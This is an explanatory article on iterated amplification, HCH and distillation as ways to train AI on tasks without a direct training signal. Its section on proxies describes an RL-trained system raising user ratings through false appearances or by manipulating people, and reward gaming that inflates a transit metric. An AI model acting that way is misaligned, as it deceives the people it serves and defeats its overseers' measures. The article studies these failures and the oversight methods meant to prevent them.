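# Iterated amplification and semi-supervised reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks without direct training data

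## Tasks with no answers to learn from

Iterated amplification trains artificial intelligence systems on questions so hard that a person could not answer them, or even grade an answer, without help. A person splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning trains a system by reward when it is practical to work out the true reward only occasionally. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposed both methods.

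Training improves a machine-learning system by adjusting it according to how good its output was. The two methods address the many tasks for which nobody has a usable way to judge the output.

### Where a training signal comes from

The training signal is the information about how good the output was. It can be example answers, labels or rewards, and common training methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

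In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with correct answers. An email provider, for instance, gathers messages that users have marked as spam or not spam, and training adjusts the model until its classifications match theirs. Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour by training a model to reproduce what an expert did. Engineers might record a driver's steering and braking alongside the view through the windscreen, then train a model to steer and brake as the driver did in each situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did. Each attempt is called an episode, and training makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. RL needs no correct answers, so a chess program can learn from a reward of one for a win and zero for a loss without anyone knowing which moves were right.

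Machine-learning theory mostly assumes a training signal is available and deals with how best to learn from it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short post for general readers, points out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere, and that a wrong signal can be worse than none because the system will learn something its designers did not intend. The technical paper behind the post, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), sorts tasks by where their signal could come from.

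Some tasks have an algorithmic signal. A few lines of code can establish who won a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order, so a computer can easily mark millions of attempts. Most useful tasks have no such program, but a person can often provide the training signal instead, either by doing the task (labelling a photograph, operating a robot by remote control) or by judging how well the model did it. For example, a passenger can usually tell whether someone is driving well, even though no formula defines good driving. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already trained systems on such judgements. People compared pairs of short clips of behaviour and chose the better one, and their choices replaced a programmed reward in Atari games and simulated robot movement.

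Neither source works for some tasks, which the 2018 paper describes as "beyond human scale". Its examples are making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier, managing the security of a large computer network and designing a public transit system. The paper presents the whole scheme as a grid with one example in each cell.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
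| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018, most machine learning used either supervised learning from human labels or RL with a programmed reward. RL from human judgement was fairly new. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column.

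A task belongs in that column only if people can neither do it nor judge how well it was done. RL from human judgement covers the common case where people can't do a task but can recognise a good performance of it, as most concert audiences can. But people can neither secure a large network themselves nor judge how well a system has defended it, because the evidence is scattered over more machines and log files than anyone can read, and an unnoticed attack looks the same as no attack.

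"Human scale" here means the scale of one person. A committee of engineers and economists with two years and a budget could probably give a sensible assessment of one transit plan, but not of each of the thousands that a model might produce in training. Part of what puts a task beyond human scale is therefore the time and money needed to judge each answer.

### Why the obvious substitutes fail

One could train on human judgement despite its faults. Christiano and colleagues consider this for comparing two transit designs, but object that human judgements "may be very far from optimal". A model trained to predict a planner's assessment of a design can, at best, reproduce that assessment. This may be useful and inexpensive, but the training does not push the model to outperform the planner on what the planner finds hard.

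Another option is to wait for real outcomes and learn from them. The quality of an economic policy eventually shows up in growth figures, and that of a transit system in how the city fares. But Christiano and colleagues put the delay for transit at ten years per data point, and in their experiments on small artificial puzzles, ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. No city will ever supply even a thousandth of that. The outcomes would also be hard to interpret, because a recession or a new motorway affects ridership too, and nobody can see how the rejected design would have done.

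So designers use a proxy, something they can measure quickly and easily that tends to go along with what they want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The 2018 paper uses the example of user satisfaction. If satisfied users are generally those a system has served well, their ratings are a fair guide to long-term benefit, which is far harder to measure. But a system trained by RL to maximize those ratings can raise them by serving people well, by keeping up false appearances, or by manipulating people into giving good ratings, and the reward does not depend on which it uses.

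People trust a proxy because it has agreed with the real goal in the cases they have seen, but those cases arose when nobody was optimizing hard for the proxy. For example, the value of a transit network might be measured by boardings, the number of times a passenger steps onto a vehicle. Among plans drawn up by ordinary planners, more boardings probably do mean a more useful network. But cutting a direct route in half, so that everyone has to change in the middle, doubles the boardings and makes the journey worse. A planner choosing among three sensible proposals would never meet that problem. A training process that tries a very large number of plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones is likely to find this trick and others that nobody thought of. This is reward gaming, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well.

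Proxies can therefore be useful, and how much harm one does depends on how strongly training optimizes for it. Christiano and colleagues go further and suggest that at large scale the mismatch could lead to "systemic crashes", but they do not test this. The mechanism at small scale is much less speculative.

A subtler alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches people act and infers their goals. If this worked for hard tasks, the inferred goal could serve as the reward even where people are bad at reaching it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it can, because the program would need an accurate model of how human thinking falls short to infer from people's actions what they would want if they could think longer and see more. The program cannot tell from the data which such model is right, because nobody observes people's true preferences. For example, a bad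 transit plan could come from a planner who wanted good service and made a mistake or from one who wanted something else.

### Which reasoning tasks lack a signal in 2026

The boundary between the columns has moved since 2018, most of all in mathematics. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The computer accepts or rejects the proof, and a training process can use that result directly as a reward. This algorithmic signal is available however hard the theorem is. Even a proof that no living mathematician could have found can be checked, provided that someone has written it in Lean.

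Models can now also do much of the writing. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalizing and checking the argument took another 17 hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI followed this in October 2026 with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and that many of the manuscripts have Lean versions.

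However, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. For the others, somebody has to read the proof. On 7 October, one day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and spread to the other two. It also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but worries about the unchecked majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de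 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had the same difficulty in February with ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review".

Even a complete Lean proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Mint and Techno-Science both note that mathematicians must still judge whether the assumptions are right, whether the result is new and whether it matters. A model trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs would learn to prove things but get no guidance on which things are worth proving.

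There is still no training signal for research that depends mostly on that sort of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for computing hardware. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help on the research itself: they searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers clearly rejected both of their papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents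 had started from sensible hypotheses, dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and written up the negative results as findings.

Two papers are a small sample, the markers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and newer models may do better. Poor performance is also different from a missing training signal, since a model can be good at a task nobody trained it on directly. The difficulty Kirgis and colleagues had in finding anyone or anything to do the marking matters more here. Each paper needed days of work from an expert on that exact question, so they could study only two. Ordinary peer review takes less expert time, but they cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second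 run. A training process could use a signal that noisy, but it would need a lot of it.

Another model could perhaps supply the reward by grading the work. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over some fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. They say that RL could bring quick progress if it had a reliable judge of research quality. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject anything. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. If that tool had supplied the reward, training would have reinforced early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected.

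The problem is even worse for policy arguments, because people disagree about who the experts are. Long-range forecasts have a correct answer, but it arrives too late to train on. The right-hand column of the 2018 grid still holds for these kinds of reasoning.

### Two proposals

Christiano worked out his answer in a series of blog posts in 2016, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a grant summary that Kumar (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute that September, already describes the difficulty: as AI systems become more capable, keeping a human in control of each decision becomes more limiting and more expensive. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) proposes that an expert train a weak agent, then work with it and think for longer to find better decisions for training the next agent, repeating the process with each new agent.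 The slides also list semi-supervised learning as a problem to solve, so the second method was part of the plan early on. By then, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) had applied the idea to teaching skills to simulated robots. The OpenAI paper of October 2018 gave iterated amplification its standard form and reported its first experiments, on puzzles whose answers the experimenters could check. That month Christiano also began collecting his earlier posts, and some by others, in a sequence called *Iterated Amplification* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

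Amplification creates a training signal where there was none. A person who could not judge a transit plan alone may be able to judge it with help from many copies of the model, each working on a smaller piece. Each such judgement takes a person's time, many runs of the model, or both, and training by reward would ordinarily require one after every episode. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is meant to reduce the number of judgements needed by learning from many episodes, only a few of which are judged this way.

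## How amplification splits a task into smaller questions

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person who splits the question, X for the model (the learner), and Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X.

### One call, step by step

A call begins with a question, Q. H thinks of a smaller question, Q1, that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it with A1. H reads A1 and asks Q2, which another copy answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H writes the final answer, A. The record of the call is (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A). The copies work independently, so the one answering Q2 has no access to Q1 unless H includes it in Q2.

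Christiano's early blog post *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example. H has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. X can't answer when asked directly, so H asks how to quantify solubility. X replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, gets 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. X could supply all the necessary facts but could not put them together, so H planned the questions and did the division.

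Each call splits the question only once, and the copies of X answer the parts directly. They can answer hard parts well only if X was trained earlier on similar questions, which H split in the same way.

### Comparing two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues also work through an example in which H compares two transit designs. H first asks which design is more useful, which costs more in total and what could go wrong with each. The table shows their breakdown of the first two questions.

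| Subquestion | Its parts | Their parts |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more useful? | Needs that each design serves well or badly | Find the routes and groups of users affected; judge each design on what matters most to them, such as reliability or cost |
| | Capacity and likely use | Measure current use and extrapolate; find the capacity of key routes and bottlenecks |
| | General performance | Estimate breakdowns and delays; compare speeds and waiting times; compare the cost of getting to and from stations |
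| Which costs more? | Non-financial costs | Find the main effects on landscape and space; estimate disruption from building and maintenance; identify social consequences |
| | Construction | Find comparable projects; work out how this one differs |
| | Maintenance | List the kinds of cost and estimate each; find comparable projects |
| | Costs now against costs later | Estimate interest rates and the return on other uses of the money; decide how much "we" prefer benefits sooner |

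Facts enter mostly in the right-hand column, and value judgements mostly when H combines the answers. For example, a copy of X can compare waiting times from the two timetables without having an opinion about what a city owes its residents.

The last row has both. Suppose the copies report that the first design costs $600 million more to build but $40 million a year less to run. If the city discounts future money at 4 per cent a year, the permanent saving is worth $1 billion today, so the first design is cheaper overall. At 8 per cent, the saving is worth only $500 million, so the second design is cheaper. Facts such as interest rates and the returns on other investments help to set the discount rate, but it also depends on how much people care about costs that fall thirty years from now, which research on transit can't settle. H then has to weigh cost against usefulness and decide which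 risks are acceptable.

A few of the smallest questions also involve values. X has to pick out the main effects on the landscape, for example, which requires some idea of which effects matter. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such judgements from H's earlier answers, along with everything else, and that it will eventually help with the weighing.

### Where the goal comes from

The goal is implicit in which questions H asks and how H combines the answers, and no one ever writes down what makes a transit system good. Two people could use identical copies of X, receive the same facts and recommend different designs, and each person's recommendation would be correct by that person's own standard.

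In reinforcement learning, designers usually fix the reward before training starts, but in amplification the model is supposed to learn the goal and the skill together. Amplification needs H because nothing else defines the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an external measure of quality, a program could search for whatever predicted that measure best, and H's way of splitting the question would be unnecessary.

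This way, nobody has to decide in advance how many minutes of waiting a ruined view is worth, but H's mistakes become part of the definition. If H always forgets to ask about noise, a model that ignores noise will match H's answers perfectly, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the omission.

### Material too large to read

Many hard questions come with more material than a person can read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in carrying out a hundred-page design document. Answering this question requires understanding the whole document, but splitting it into smaller questions may not. The human expert, H, can ask separately about risks in construction, financing and operation without opening the document. The financing question can then be split into questions about what each chapter assumes about borrowing. Eventually a question depends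 on a single fact, such as the interest rate on page 62, and H can look at that page.

H therefore sees only small parts of the material, while X may process all of it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, X processed each body of material once and reused that work for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

They present this as a hope, and some documents would cause trouble. Suppose two chapters each rely on the other's emergency fund to cover an overrun. Neither looks wrong alone, and comparing every pair of pages in a hundred-page document would take 4,950 comparisons. H could instead ask what each chapter assumes about the others and compare the answers, but this works only if H thinks to ask and X identifies the assumption when it reads the chapter.

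### Why any improvement is enough

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. This is trivially true at the start of training, because X answers at random and Amplify^H(X) is in effect just H. The assumption becomes more demanding as X improves, since H's splitting of the task must still improve on the answer X could give directly.

Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies of the model working together do only "10% better" than one, their answers are still worth learning from. This inefficiency is acceptable because the team is used only to produce training examples, whereas a company that needed ten employees to do slightly better than one would soon close.

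They give two other reasons why copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, so H can use them even on a task where each step depends on the last, which a human team would struggle to divide. The copies also have no careers to protect or rivals to undermine, because training has given them no purpose except to solve the problem. This last reason assumes that training has worked as intended, which is a large assumption because the method is meant to bring that about.

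Human teams also have the advantage that their members know different things, so a lawyer may catch what an engineer misses. Copies of X share the same knowledge and blind spots, so a second copy asked to check the first may only repeat the mistake. H benefits mainly by giving the copies different parts of the problem.

Christiano and colleagues cite human organizations as evidence that coordination can help, since organizations often far outperform individuals despite their politics and inefficiency. They leave a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

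### A tree of people

Repeating amplification leads to an idealized limit. Suppose X starts out giving no answers, so the first amplified system is H alone. If training then made X a perfect imitation of that system, H would consult copies of H in the next call. After another perfect round, those copies could each consult copies of their own. If everyone asked ten subquestions, a tree with six levels below the top would contain 1,111,111 copies of H, each working for perhaps a day.

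Christiano calls the version with no bottom level HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It answers any question exactly as H would if H could consult HCH. In *Capability amplification* he argues that, under some simple mathematical assumptions, repeated amplification converges to a system very similar to HCH.

HCH precisely describes what training should approximate, although nobody could build its infinite tree. In 2016 Christiano knew of no better way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought this one had plenty of problems. HCH also helps to identify tasks that are out of reach, because no number of rounds of amplification will produce a model that can do what copies of H could not do together. Christiano's example of a difficult case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity when each copy of H works for one day and has never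 encountered calculus. Probably no copy could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies who could still write correct sentences about it.

### What the tree could compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives one estimate of how powerful such a tree could be. The argument replaces H with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P.

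A much larger class is PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives counting prime numbers as an example. Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but there are about 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits. A computer could test them one at a time and store only the running total, which would take little memory but an impractical amount of time. Even with the best known shortcut, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits.

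Amplification could count the primes in a range by repeatedly halving it. H asks one copy of X how many primes are in the lower half, asks another about the upper half, and adds the two answers. If each copy answers as H would with further copies to consult, the range shrinks to a single number after 100 levels, and H can test that number directly. The final count is then exact, even though no step is harder than an addition or a primality test.

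Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved their PSPACE result for debate, a related method in which two models argue and a human judge picks the winner. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, later proved that several forms of amplification can also reach PSPACE. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows that one of these forms can reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. That form can reach the larger class because questions about a long computation can refer back to its earlier steps, which can make the tree exponentially deep.

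These results address the worry that a limited H must limit the whole tree, but they assume away most of the practical difficulties. The program standing in for H never makes a mistake, whereas if each of the 1,111,111 people in the smaller tree had a one in ten thousand chance of error, about 111 of their answers would be wrong. The proofs also assume that training with unlimited computing power produces an optimal X, and that there is a correct way to split the problem. Halving works for counting primes because the two counts add up to the total, but no comparable rule exists for judging the merits of an economic policy.

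People may also lack the minimum ability the method needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate improves on the judge's own ability only if the judge is already capable enough. The same may well be true of H in amplification.

The theory also leaves out H's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) observes that earlier work on debate ignored how often the judge has to consult the transcript, and proves that the number of checks need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the problem. This is encouraging for debate, but H has more to do in amplification than check a transcript, including writing the subquestions and combining the answers.

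*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objects more generally that no existing theory of how agents reason implies that a scheme like HCH would work, and that even if one did, it would still be hard to show that humans fit the theory. Christiano replied that he hoped for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each, and did not expect a formal one. The PSPACE proof does not supply that evidence, because it replaces the human with a program.

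### A workspace with external memory

In the version described so far, a copy of X answers one question and does nothing else in the call. Amplification is more elaborate in ALBA, the earlier proposal that Christiano presented in his 2017 slides as a way to build up reward functions for RL. Copies of the model operate on a shared workspace, much as a processor operates on a computer's memory. At each step, a copy sees a small part of the workspace and decides what should happen next.

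The workspace consists of messages, which are short texts containing pointers to other messages or to copies of the model. A long report could be one message with a pointer to each chapter, and each chapter could point to its paragraphs. A copy can follow a pointer, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by answering the question it was asked. Because messages can include pointers, one copy can ask another to find the weakest argument in a report that neither has read. The system can also produce the final output in pieces by asking for its first character and then for the rest.

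*Capability amplification* sketches a similar scheme in which copies can also run ordinary programs on the external memory. For example, a program could sort a million fares so that a copy only has to look at the ten highest.

Copies in the workspace persist, so they can be asked follow-up questions. This is convenient, but it makes the purpose of splitting less clear, because one copy could in principle keep working on the whole problem until it was solved. ALBA also has to ensure that the process ends, so the first copy receives a budget of, for example, a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks another for help must hand over part of its budget. When a copy's budget runs out, it must reply immediately with whatever it has.

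A billion operations per decision would be far too many for everyday use. Training is meant to avoid this computation by teaching a single copy to give the final answer directly.

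## How the learner is trained on the combined answers

Distillation means training a fast model, here a single copy of X, to give directly the answers that a slower process produces. X may need millions of example answers to train on, too many for a person like H to produce, even with help from copies of X. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H' ("H prime"), to imitate H.

### Four processes at once

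Their 2018 algorithm runs four processes at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X. The computer records every subquestion H asks and every final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict what H would do at each point.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. The computer saves each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the saved pairs by supervised learning, so it learns to predict the final answer from the question alone.

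H' needs much less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. For example, H might split every comparison of transit designs in the same way. H' could learn this method from a modest number of records, whereas X has to learn answers that differ for every pair of designs. Christiano and colleagues expect the same to hold for real tasks, since splitting a task with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without X.

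H' has to keep learning as X changes, because what H does next depends on X's last answer. Early in training, most of X's answers are nonsense, and in the 2018 experiments H responded with a question mark whenever the answers contradicted each other or didn't settle the question. If H' trained only on examples from that period, it would learn to give up but learn little about what H does with a sensible answer. H therefore keeps answering some questions throughout training.

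### Learning from a moving target

H can answer the easiest questions without help, and X soon learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers as subanswers to slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those as well. Every improvement in X improves the amplified system that X is learning from, so X "chases this moving target", as Christiano and colleagues put it.

Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the saved answer to a question can change during training. For a hard question, it might be a question mark early on and correct later. X trains on each saved pair about ten times before the computer discards it, so early mistakes don't stay in the data for long. To answer subquestions, Christiano and colleagues used a running average of X over about 1,000 training steps instead of the latest version. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable without slowing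 it much.

In the most closely examined experiment, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right.

### A worked example

That experiment used permutations, which are rearrangements of a set. For example, a permutation σ could send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 back to 1. The notation σ^k(x) means the number reached by starting at x and applying σ k times. The question is what σ^13(1) equals.

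H can look up a single step, such as σ(4), and always gets the correct result. Christiano and colleagues call such look-ups primitive questions, and they are the only way that facts about the permutation reach the amplified system, apart from X's answers. For anything longer, H halves the power:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, the call goes as follows:

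1. H asks X for σ^6(1), and X answers 6.
2. H asks another copy of X for σ^6(6), and it answers 4.
3. H looks up σ(4), which is 6, and gives 6 as the final answer.

The computer saves the question "σ^13(1)" with the answer 6, and X trains on that pair. The pair leaves out the two intermediate results.

This only works if X can already calculate sixth powers. X learned those from earlier calls, in which H split a sixth power into two third powers. H can find a third power without help, using three look-ups. X therefore learns powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

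Distillation saves work because the trained X receives the permutation and the question σ^13(1) and produces the answer, 6, in one step, with no subquestions. Halving alone saves no work, because if H and the copies of X split every question down to single steps, they would need thirteen look-ups, as many as following the arrows by hand.

X may find the answer by a different method. All seven numbers lie on one loop, so fourteen steps lead back to 1, and thirteen steps must end at the number just before it, which is 6. The training data doesn't favour halving over this shortcut. Christiano and colleagues expect the learned method generally to differ from H's, and consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. But the difference also means that H's subquestions don't explain how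 X reached its answer.

A model can't always learn to do in one step what a large tree of questions does. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) illustrate this with multiplication in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only simple products remain. But a small neural network can't learn to multiply numbers of up to six digits in one step, even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers will usually be harder. They suggest using the fast model where it is reliable and the slower amplified version elsewhere.

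### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, using a short program as H. For each puzzle, the table gives a simplified version of the program's rule and the number of times the program was consulted during training.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does σ^k send x? | Apply half the power twice, with one more look-up if k is odd | 7,000 |
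| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | In a network of separate trees, what is the label of the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
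| Wildcard search | What do the values of all binary strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

In the shortest-path rule, H doesn't know which point comes first on the route, so H asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second one by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both points are next to x, H asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. Comparing the guesses improves the answer without making the question smaller.

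Training started with puzzles of size 8, which in the permutation puzzle means a permutation of eight elements. Whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's saved answers, not counting question marks, the program increased the puzzle size, up to a maximum of 64. It could do this without knowing the true answers. X had to learn a general method because each permutation was new and random, and there are about 10^89 permutations of 64 elements.

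For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning, with the same gradual increase in size. These answers were available because the puzzles have efficient solutions, which the experimenters pretended not to know, and X learned without them. Amplification solved all five puzzles with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with supervised learning. OpenAI describes the aim as matching supervised learning with less information.

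Amplification's largest saving was in the use of H. It needed at most 24,000 calls to H for any puzzle, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. X still trained on a vast number of examples, but X and H' generated them. Generating each example required running X and H' between three and ten times, which took about as long as training on it. This roughly doubled the computation per question, but training took no longer because a second machine generated the examples in parallel.

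If a person took a minute over each call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, which a research project could manage. At an hour each, they would take about twelve years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls than these puzzles did.

### Four simplifications

Christiano and colleagues list four ways in which the experiments were easier than the problem they want to solve. The most important is that no human took part. A program split the same kind of question by the same exact rule every time, which made it unusually easy for H' to imitate. A person comparing transit designs would phrase things differently from one day to the next, forget a consideration and sometimes change their mind. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting questions usefully, or whether a model could learn to imitate them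 if they did. Christiano and colleagues thought that imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. Such models are much easier to get in 2026, but that doesn't show that people can split questions usefully.

The puzzles also have answers that a computer can check, which made them sensible for a first test because the experimenters could tell whether the method had worked. But on a policy question, they would see only how often X agreed with the amplified system, and the two could agree 85 per cent of the time while both were wrong.

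The third simplification is that X learned by copying the amplified system's answers in every experiment. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to define a reward and train X to maximize it by reinforcement learning.

The fourth concerns which questions X practises on. X has to practise on the subquestions that H will ask as well as the questions that people care about, or it will answer the subquestions poorly. In the permutation puzzle, if k had been chosen at random from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have been about the 32nd power or higher, and only 3 per cent about squares or cubes, on which everything else depends. Christiano and colleagues instead made each of the five ranges (2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on) equally likely. They could do this because they knew exactly what H would ask. A designer who started with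 questions about economic policy would have to find out which subquestions come up and how often X should practise each, and the experiments don't test whether this is feasible.

Evans and colleagues also point out that, unlike in real tasks, each puzzle had its own model and H split the puzzle into smaller ones of the same sort. A transit question breaks down into questions about engineering, finance and what residents want, so one model would have to learn all of these together.

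### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

The training loop closely resembles expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced and tested on the board game Hex. A slow "expert" chooses each move by simulating thousands of continuations, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to predict the expert's choices. The expert then uses the apprentice to focus on promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, so the apprentice can learn from it again. The expert corresponds to Amplify^H(X) and the apprentice to X.

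In Hex, after training on the expert's moves, the network played about as well without any search as the expert did with 10,000 simulations per move, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network then guided the expert's search, the expert won 97 per cent of games against its unguided version. Guidance halved the speed of the search, but doubling the simulations without guidance would have won only 56 per cent of games.

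AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses the same loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Its network produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Training adjusts the network to reduce

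(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here π is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at, and z is the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second term teaches the network to copy the search, much as X copies the amplified system. The first makes v match the actual result, which the rules of the game determine. Amplification has nothing that corresponds to this external objective.

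This difference could make amplification less stable. Christiano compared the two methods in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), a blog post about AlphaZero's predecessor. The commenter Charlie Steiner noted that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the program always gets some real information. Another commenter asked whether amplification is grounded too, because eventually H answers without consulting anyone. Steiner agreed this is true of the training data, but said the amplified system still has no equivalent of a game's result while working on an answer. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

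In those experiments, training remained stable without an external objective. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because every look-up was correct and H never made a mistake.

Christiano hopes to replace the game search with a way of improving X that preserves its goals, and then to repeat the process until X is very capable. Ofer, another commenter, objected that ordinary supervised learning isn't guaranteed to preserve those goals, and thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach. The puzzles tested only whether X gave the right answers, so they can't show whether training preserves its goals.

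### Distilling long reasoning since 2025

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers routinely distil this ability into smaller or faster models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that training small models on chains written by large ones often works better than training the small models directly by RL. It also reports that large models can develop sophisticated reasoning from rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A small model trained on such a model's chains still depends on an external objective, even if its own training never uses it.

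The small model's training often includes the objective as well. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that were too expensive to train by RL. The researchers distilled each into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained the small models with a reward for accurate answers. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning to the usual reward for accuracy.

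Work on splitting questions has developed in the same way. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write subquestions and rewards it when they help a second model reach a known correct answer. The first model can find ways to split questions that no person would have thought of, whereas H' can only imitate H. But the method needs correct answers to train on, so it can't replace H on tasks without known answers.

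Other papers use the name "distillation and amplification" for quite different methods. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses it for training on five million examples in which a stronger model from DeepSeek operates software in test environments, whereas Christiano's scheme has no stronger model to learn from.

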